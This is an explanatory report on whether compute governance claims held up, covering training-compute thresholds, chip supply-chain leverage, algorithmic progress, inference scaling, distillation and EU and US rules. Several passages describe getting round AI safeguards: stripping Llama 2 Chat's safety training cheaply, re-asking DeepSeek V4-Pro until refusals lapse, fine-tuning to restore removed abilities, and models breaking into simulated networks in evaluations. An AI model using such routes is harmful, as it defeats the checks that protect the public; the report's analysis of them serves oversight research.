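# Which early claims of compute governance research have held up?

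## What did compute governance researchers claim, and what would count as being right?

Compute governance is the idea that governments can oversee or restrain artificial intelligence (AI) by acting on the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. A government might require companies to report very large computations, block exports of advanced chips to a rival state, or pay for universities to have more compute. The research literature is small and mostly dates from 2018 to 2024, and governments began acting while researchers were still debating. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

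Compute governance researchers expected training compute to indicate which models were dangerous, and large training runs to be hard to hide. They also thought that within a few years chips could report how they were being used or enforce rules, and that a concentrated supply chain would give a handful of countries real power over who gets compute.

### Operations, chips and data centres

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through data. This process is called training, and the computation that produces a model is a training run. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

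In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) work through an example using Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs more than 500,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 A100s for a year. Chips run well below top speed in real training, so the true requirement is larger. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of that size would cost about $70 million, assuming a low hourly rate for a newer chip and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

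Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model gives many answers, and by 2024 most AI compute went to inference. The difference between training and inference matters to regulators because training a leading model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A single copy of the finished model can run on a few dozen chips or fewer, and anyone who holds the parameters can copy them.

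Developers also refine a model after its main training run, called pre-training. Heim and Koessler found that refinement usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They recommended leaving this compute out of the count, even though refinement could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

A company, usually Nvidia, designs the chips' circuits. A factory then prints them onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, the factory needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other plants cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips. Data-centre operators buy the finished chips and network them into clusters, so that thousands can work on one task. Most AI developers rent time on these clusters from a cloud provider, which outside China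 is usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives figures on how narrow this chain is. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, had about 90% of the 2020 market for making other firms' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. By the paper's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022 were AI chips, so rules on AI chips could leave phones, laptops and games consoles unaffected.

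### The framework of February 2024

Sastry and colleagues wrote the fullest statement of the case for compute governance. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various universities and institutes, and they note on the first page that no author necessarily agrees with every claim. They argue that compute matters a great deal to the most advanced models and that governments can control it.

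For the first part they relied on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers put more compute into training. Developers had acted accordingly. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on larger clusters. Sastry and colleagues added that scaling laws predict the error but not particular abilities, which can appear suddenly.

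The second part rests on four properties.

Compute is *detectable*, because a large cluster needs a building the size of several football fields and a lot of electricity. By the paper's estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Compute is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Ideas are harder to restrict, as the US government found when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its *supply chain is concentrated*, for the reasons above.

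Sastry and colleagues then rated the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
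| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are comparative judgements. A "high" means that compute is easier to govern than data or talent, not that governing it is easy. The column for the trained model also explains why these researchers wanted to act early, because copies of a model are hard to find once it exists.

Sastry and colleagues argued that the four properties could give governments three capacities. *Visibility* is knowing who is building advanced AI, for instance because cloud providers report their largest customers. *Allocation* is influencing who gets to build what, through subsidies or export controls (legal rules that require a licence to send certain goods to certain buyers). *Enforcement* is making sure that developers follow the rules, for instance by limiting how many chips can be linked together or by requiring several parties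 to approve a very large run before the chips will start. Sastry and colleagues did not recommend particular policies. They thought some of the ideas were much closer to ready than others, and they called enforcement through the hardware itself "highly speculative".

Parts of this case were already several years old. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that hardware is more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor, and less able to escape regulation. Hwang also warned that this advantage "may not be permanent", because new methods might need less computing power, and worries about access to chips might push people to find such methods. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed security features for AI chips, careful accounting of the compute used by a single project, and public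 funding for academic computing. They suggested that good accounts could let an auditor notice when a company had more computing power than its declared projects explained. They expected these measures to bring incremental improvements, not a decisive solution. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave the most engineering detail, proposing a design in which chips keep records that inspectors can check later and listing the unsolved problems on which the design depended.

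### Four claims, each in two strengths

Four claims in this literature are specific enough to test against events. Each has a modest form, close to what the researchers wrote, and a strong form. Few researchers published the strong forms, but a law or treaty that relied on compute alone would work only if they were true.

**Training compute identifies dangerous models.** In the modest form of this claim, a compute threshold is a useful first filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, and decisions about those models then depend on testing them. Heim and Koessler take this position, calling training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, as does error with ability and ability with risk. In the strong form, the threshold alone separates dangerous models above it from models below it that are safe to ignore.

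**Outsiders can detect large training runs.** The modest version of this claim is that the biggest AI data centres are so large and use so much power that outsiders can find them and estimate their capacity. The strong version adds that outsiders can tell what the operators are training inside, with or without the operators' help. Shavit wrote that large runs leave a "large physical and logistical footprint", but also that nothing easily visible separates training for social benefit from training for crime, since both use the same hardware. Later work took a position in between. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with serious effort. One of its schemes involves building special verification hardware and installing it in the data centres.

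**Chips could report or enforce rules within a few years.** *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that many chips already had much of the necessary machinery, but not in a form that would stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close that gap. The modest version of the claim is that these firms could build such protections if they did the work. The strong version is that by about the start of 2028, AI chips in ordinary use would reliably block forbidden uses, even when their owners tried to defeat the mechanism.

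**A concentrated supply chain gives lasting leverage.** *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), went through the steps of chipmaking to show where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. A companion CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, described certain machines, materials, design software and design licences as "chokepoints" that China could "for now" get only from those countries. It advised them to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips, which makes sense only if the dependence could end. The modest form of the claim is that a few countries can decide who gets advanced chips while the supply chain stays concentrated. The strong form is that they would keep this power even if a large state made a determined attempt to build its own chain.

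### The caveats in print

By early 2024 the researchers had published a long list of ways compute governance could fail, including hidden sites. Sastry and colleagues wrote that an operator might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer and they expected it to cost much more. They also pointed out that finding a data centre isn't enough, because most large ones hold general-purpose machines and a satellite image does not show what those machines are doing.

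Decentralised training would also weaken detection. If developers could split one run across many smaller sites, there would be no single huge cluster to find. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to spread a run over great numbers of gaming chips, the extreme version of this approach. Shavit thought that a run split between several data centres could still be inspected as long as each one used high-end chips. Consumer chips were harder to deal with, as were the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that manufacturers had already sold, many without the necessary security features.

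The broadest caveat is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability. Each year this makes any fixed level of ability harder to govern. Sastry and colleagues answered that the compute needed to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would fall, but the compute needed to build the best model of the day would keep rising. The best models would therefore still come from a few large developers whom a regulator could watch. By their own account, this holds only while extra compute keeps producing worthwhile improvements. Their answer also concerns who gets a capability first, so it is less reassuring about capabilities that are dangerous no matter who has them. Heim and Koessler raised the related possibility that pre-training might come to matter less for a model's final capabilities, though they expected any such change to be gradual.

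Some models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues accepted that if narrow models like this could do serious harm, controls on compute might miss them. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Controls on compute might also miss cheap changes to an existing model. With $200 and one graphics processor, researchers had removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

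Sastry and colleagues noted that buyers were already trying to evade the American export controls by smuggling chips, using chips that the rules did not cover, or renting computing power through the cloud. Over a longer period, they feared "decoupling", in which the controls push China to build a separate supply chain, gradually removing the leverage.

### What would count as being right

A claim's publication date matters first, because only later events can test it. Sastry and colleagues described chip smuggling and the 10²⁶ reporting rule in 2024, when both already existed, so neither counts as a successful forecast. In 2018, Hwang expected export controls to play a significant role in shaping AI hardware, and the controls of October 2022 are a fair test of that claim.

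The strength of the claim matters as much. The claim that compute works as a first filter fails if dangerous models regularly fall below the threshold, or if so many harmless ones exceed it that regulators cannot examine them properly. A harmless model above the threshold does not refute that claim, since a first filter is expected to catch some. A very large AI data centre that ran for years without outsiders noticing would count against the modest claim about detection, while a known data centre whose owner kept its training runs secret would count only against the strong one. Smuggled chips show that enforcement is incomplete, but they still come from the same few factories. Advanced chips made in quantity without American or allied equipment would be evidence that the leverage from controlling the supply chain was disappearing.

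A conditional claim can't be tested until its condition is met. CNAS estimated how long the work would take once leading firms took it on, but did not predict that they would. If no firm makes a serious attempt, the estimate stays untested, though a government that was counting on the chips still won't have them. If firms do try, and outside attackers can still break the result after four years of work, the estimate was wrong.

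Failures that the researchers predicted count differently from surprises. If better algorithms make dangerous capabilities possible below a legal threshold, the law has failed and anyone who believed the strong claim was mistaken, but the researchers who warned of this deserve credit. A failure that none of the caveats covered would reflect worse on their understanding of the subject. But a long enough list of caveats can excuse almost any outcome, so it is fair to judge researchers on what they said about size and speed as well as direction. Heim and Koessler deserve credit for naming the possibility that pre-training would become less important, but they also said this would happen slowly, so a sudden change would count as a miss.

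## Does training compute pick out the models with dangerous capabilities?

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists needs an early warning sign. Heim and Koessler propose using training compute. They link compute to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk.

### How compute connects to risk

Researchers have measured the step from compute to error most carefully. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, called a token, and its *loss* is a score for how badly it predicts. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used formula:

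L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers fit the other constants to real training runs. As N or D grows, its term shrinks, though each doubling helps less than the last. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so developers who know their compute budget can choose N and D and forecast the loss fairly well before they start.

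Loss matters to a regulator only because it affects what a model can do. Forecasters often convert loss into test accuracy with an S-shaped curve. While loss is high, the model fails almost every question, and reducing the loss barely changes accuracy. Accuracy then climbs steeply over a short range of loss before levelling off. A dangerous ability could therefore appear within a modest increase in compute. Heim and Koessler add that some jumps come from the scoring, because partial progress doesn't show up when only perfect answers get credit. They also mention tasks on which larger models did worse, though even larger models improved again on some of them.

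How much risk a capability creates depends heavily on the world outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of the people who want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. As these conditions change, a model that poses a serious threat one year could become manageable a few years later.

Measuring risk directly would avoid all these steps, and some industries do it. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a rule like that, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, meaning abilities that trigger extra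 safety measures when a model shows them. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

But a company can test for these abilities only once it has a model, whereas it can estimate training compute from its plans. This is a large part of why Heim and Koessler would check compute first and test capabilities second. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of carrying out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. They also consider compute hard to manipulate. A developer can sometimes lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable, but training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker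 model.

### The dispute with Hooker

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concluded that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of the evidence is of small models outperforming larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

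These comparisons are weaker than they look because they measure model size in parameters, not the training operations on which the laws base their thresholds. By the 6 × N × D rule, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much training compute as a 160-billion-parameter model if it is trained on 20 times as much text. Developers trained small models on more and more text in those years, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency came from compute that a parameter count leaves out. The rest is real, and Hooker attributes it to cleaner data and better methods of refining a model after pre-training.

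Hooker's argument about forecasting is stronger. Scaling laws do not predict particular abilities, so nobody could say at what level of compute a given danger would appear, and no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number. A threshold that is too low leaves regulators with too many models to examine, and one that is too high becomes "decorative". Counting operations also puts two models in the same class even if only one has had safety training.

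Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They argue that a first filter only has to exclude the vast majority of models, which almost certainly can't cause large-scale harm, and that later tests can clear any harmless models that remain.

This is a good answer about false alarms, but it doesn't help with misses, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach the later tests. Heim and Koessler were aware of this problem and suggested that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements in refinement. They also expected regulators to revise the threshold over time.

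The two papers agree more than their tone suggests. Hooker wanted a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, and a risk index that combines several measures. Heim and Koessler discussed pairing compute with capability tests or user numbers. The papers differ mainly on how fast the relationship between compute and risk changes. Heim and Koessler counted on gradual change, while Hooker thought it was already changing too fast for any fixed threshold.

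### What tests of dangerous capability show

Doctors judge a screening test by the share of sick people it flags (sensitivity) and the share of healthy people it clears (specificity). For a compute threshold, sensitivity is the share of dangerous models above it, and specificity is the share of harmless models below it.

A compute threshold can easily achieve high specificity, meaning that it rarely flags harmless models, because nearly all models are small. Heim and Koessler found that, as of July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model above 10²⁵ operations, Inflection-2, and none above 10²⁶. Outside estimates placed a few others above 10²⁵, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. A 10²⁵ threshold would probably have flagged GPT-4 wrongly, at least for biology. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article defending thresholds, treated it as known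 that models like GPT-4 could not design biological weapons.

A compute threshold could exclude nearly all models that lack dangerous capabilities, yet most of the models it flags could still lack them if dangerous models are rare enough. This could happen as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median for 10²⁶ FLOP is 81. A regulator could examine a handful of models a year in depth, but dozens would require a much larger staff or quicker tests.

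Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because it requires a compute figure and a danger test for the same model. Some of the best public tests concern cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break into them. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted way in.

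| Model | Availability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | The Last Ones: 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | The Last Ones: finished in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | The Last Ones: about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | The Last Ones: less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy: never solved |
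| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy: solved in every completed run |

AISI turned off the three OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Neither network had active defenders.

AISI doesn't report training compute for the models in these results. An outsider can sometimes estimate it for an open-weight model, if the developer publishes both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, but companies with closed models seldom publish either. Readers therefore can't tell from these results whether any model in the table falls above or below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, or calculate what share of the models with dangerous capabilities either threshold would catch.

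The results do support a weaker version of the claim. On AISI's tests, the most capable models have always been closed. Transformer's article argued that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear first among them. Skill at cyberattacks also seems to be linked to general ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a measure of general capability should detect this skill even when the developer did not aim for it.

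Compute is much less useful for telling one leading model from another. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. A compute threshold could have separated the two only if a regulator had happened to set it between them. The size of the jump also depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its medium ones from 15% to 30%. Neither model solved any challenge in its top category. This is a large improvement, but smaller than the one on Zero Energy. The difference between the two tests fits Heim and Koessler's remark about all-or-nothing scoring.

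Open-weight models are the most likely place to find dangerous capabilities that training compute fails to pick out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI cautions that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will soon match the larger jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

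Developers can reduce training compute by using better methods, letting models think for longer, copying from stronger models, or specialising in a narrow field. Whether any of these models used less compute than a legal threshold depends on how much these approaches save. The approaches save different amounts and call for different remedies.

### Algorithmic progress

The most careful recent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Individual tests become too easy within a few years, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them into a single capability scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that a model's capability score, C, depends on its training compute, F, in this way:

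C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models, because models of the same generation share methods and data. The average estimate was 0.168. They found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

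The size of the yearly fall is very uncertain. The estimate is 5-fold from the first Llama generation alone, 4-fold from Llama 2 and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is from no fall to 50-fold. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to check. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 2- to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold from the literature.

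How long a threshold stays useful depends heavily on these rates. If the compute needed for a capability falls r-fold a year, it takes ln 10 / ln r years to fall tenfold. Suppose a capability took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when the United States introduced its reporting threshold. The table gives the time until 10²⁵ operations would be enough, and the number of operations that would be enough by December 2026.

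| Yearly fall | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The 60-fold annual rate in the bottom row is not credible as a steady rate. If it had held, anyone could now reproduce the world's largest training run of 2023 with 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single A100 chip at top speed could perform in less than two weeks. A 60-fold rate might describe a short burst or a particular skill. Even at 6-fold a year, any fixed threshold weakens by a factor of ten every 15 months.

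Some dangerous capabilities may still be out of reach below the threshold, depending on how much compute they took in the first place. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model able to solve Zero Energy took 10²⁷ operations. If the compute needed fell 6-fold a year, a later developer could match that model with 10²⁶ operations after 15 months, and with 10²⁵ after about two and a half years. During that time the threshold would still cover anyone who repeated the work, and regulators could lower it. But Barnett points out that each reduction brings in more developers and smaller clusters, and that governing AI through compute would no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

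### Longer thinking

Algorithmic progress makes a training compute threshold less effective over years, but inference scaling can do so as soon as someone has the model, because it means using more compute each time the model runs. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best, without adding to its training compute.

Ord (2025) estimates the size of the effect in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference compute often improved results as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. Ord takes a middle value and treats each tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained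 with 10²⁴ × 10^(0.7 × 4), or about 10²⁷, operations. Its training compute would be well below both the European and the American thresholds, even though it would perform like a model above them.

Many techniques reach a point where giving a model more compute to answer a question stops helping, and researchers must find new methods to get past it. Ord wrote that researchers were finding them quickly, and noted that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making good use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains from extra compute are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Breaking into a computer network fits both descriptions. AISI has found that giving AI agents more compute during a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they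 can solve.

Ord reasoned that if advanced models needed a great deal of inference, stolen or openly released parameters would be worth less, because users would still have to pay to run the models. AISI's prices from July 2026 suggest that this cost gives little protection against cyberattacks. An attempt at The Last Ones using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

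Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a rough check on how much reasoning models gained in practice. GPT-4o, which Ord takes to be the base model for o3, scores 1.77. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scores 2.28 at its high setting, and o3 scores 2.51. With k at 0.168, o1's gain over GPT-4o is equivalent to about a 20-fold increase in training compute, and o3's to about an 80-fold increase. These figures are sensitive to k, and with the values from the separate Llama generations, o3's could be anywhere from 40 to nearly 500. The gains come from extra training in how to reason as well as from the reasoning itself, and the scale's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models do best.

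This is hard to reconcile with what Heim and Koessler expected in 2024. The highest benefit they gave for refinement after pre-training was 20-fold, and even the lowest figure for o3 is about twice that. They also thought such methods were unlikely to lift a model to the level of one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, but by this measure o3 came close to that within about a year. The ranking of models changed too. On the same scale, o1-mini at its high setting scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced as its largest model. Ho and colleagues also found that frontier progress had almost doubled in speed from about April 2024, although their method often detects accelerations that are not there. Heim and Koessler had foreseen the shift away from pre-training, but it came much faster than they expected.

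The error matters less if the companies that do the most pre-training also adopt the new methods. Heim and Koessler noted that some improvements work better on larger models. When all companies use reasoning, the models with the most training compute may again be the most capable, and a threshold would still identify them. But it can miss smaller models, which can now do more than you would expect from their training compute.

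A revised threshold could also count inference, but Ord sees a difficulty because the present rules place each model above or below the threshold, while the amount of inference depends on how someone uses the model and can differ from one task to the next. He suggests a compromise that covers all models above 10²⁶ operations, and those above a lower figure such as 10²⁴ if their developers trained them to benefit from long reasoning. That would be more complicated, and regulators would have to decide what counts as such training.

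### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lowers the compute count in another way. The stronger model's developer has already spent the compute needed to find good answers, and the new model learns from them. If training the stronger model took 10²⁶ operations and training the new one took 10²⁴, counting only the second misses 99% of the compute behind the new model's abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to reach comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold.

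It is unclear how much compute distillation saves in general. The saving depends on the teacher, the skill, and how many of the teacher's answers the student's developer can get. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress, because the teacher's contribution would distort the relationship between a model's training compute and its capability.

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured gives a rough idea of how much distillation might have to explain. If the compute needed for a capability falls 6-fold a year, it falls by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8 over that period. Better methods alone would therefore let GLM-5.2 match its closed predecessors with about a third to a half of their compute. If its developer used only a tenth or a hundredth, something else must have made up the difference, and distillation would be an obvious candidate. AISI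 doesn't give the training compute for GLM-5.2 or the closed models, so this calculation is a way to test for distillation, not evidence that it took place.

A compute threshold can still work as a first filter despite distillation, at least when a danger is new. If the student model's teacher is a leading model with a very large training run, the teacher should already have crossed the threshold and been tested. The regulator then knows about the danger before the student exists. However, the threshold can't stop the danger from spreading to models that fall below it. A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's, and a recital of the EU AI Act does something similar by including the generation of synthetic data in the total. But someone who collects answers from another company's model may not know how much compute went into it.

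### Narrow biological models

The causes of error so far concern general-purpose models. For specialised biological tools, compute may never have been a good guide to capabilities. Heim and Koessler describe AlphaFold 2's small training run as typical of these tools, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. There is also much less evidence of scaling laws in this field, and data quality matters more. Heim and Koessler were uncertain whether a compute threshold for biology made sense.

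The separate American threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models produced both false positives and false negatives early on. Hooker noted that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it by a factor of about six, and that models of this kind did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b both had some ability to work with biological sequences, but probably neither would have counted as a biological model.

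For these tools, it may be more useful to check the contents of the training data than the amount of compute. In October 2026, AISI reported on an attempt to make open-weight protein models safer by removing selected data before pre-training. The filtering was effective and selective, so two models with nearly the same training compute can differ in a dangerous ability because of what their developers left out. AISI also found that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that using it to restore the dangerous ability would hardly change the model's total training compute.

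## How have compute thresholds worked once written into law?

Governments set their thresholds before anyone could say how much compute it would take to produce a model that poses a given danger. The main examples are in a presidential order, an EU law and three US state bills.

| Rules | Threshold (operations) | Other criteria | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Separate reporting for very large clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 |
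| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate models below the line | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Signed December 2025, to take effect January 2027 |

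### Executive Order 14110

Under Biden's order, a company had to tell the federal government if it was developing, or planning to develop, a model above the threshold. It also had to report how it protected the model's parameters from theft and the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting duty would push them to do so, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

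Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies counted their own operations, and there was no rule for fine-tuning. The order required the Commerce Department to replace the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations with its own technical conditions and keep them up to date. In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

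The order therefore offers little evidence about how well a threshold works. It was aimed at future models, and none had officially crossed the threshold by July 2024. Kumar and Manning count two publicly available models above it in April 2025, three months after the revocation. Companies may have reported planned runs in the meantime, but any such reports were not public.

### How the European threshold works

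The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. As a rough test for the lower tier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) combine a threshold of 10²³ operations with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Developers in this tier must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

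The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. Developers of open-source models lose the exemptions they would have had in the lower tier.

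A developer can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop once it tells the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a weak objection does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of users and parameters, and the quality and quantity of the training data.

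In the EU, too, developers calculate their own training compute. The Commission's guidelines let them estimate it either from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but prefers it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and data in one number. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the law.

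### Counting fine-tuning

The recital that adds synthetic data to the EU's compute total also adds fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting fine-tuning, partly because scaling laws describe only pre-training. It was also impractical to count because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model.

The Commission dealt with that last problem by treating the original developer differently from everyone else. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the original developer does to its model is part of that model's life cycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. If the model has systemic risk and the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure,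 the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Very few modifiers will reach a third of the original model's training compute, because fine-tuning usually takes so little. This spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but the Commission will almost never learn through the compute threshold that someone has used a little compute to remove a model's safety training.

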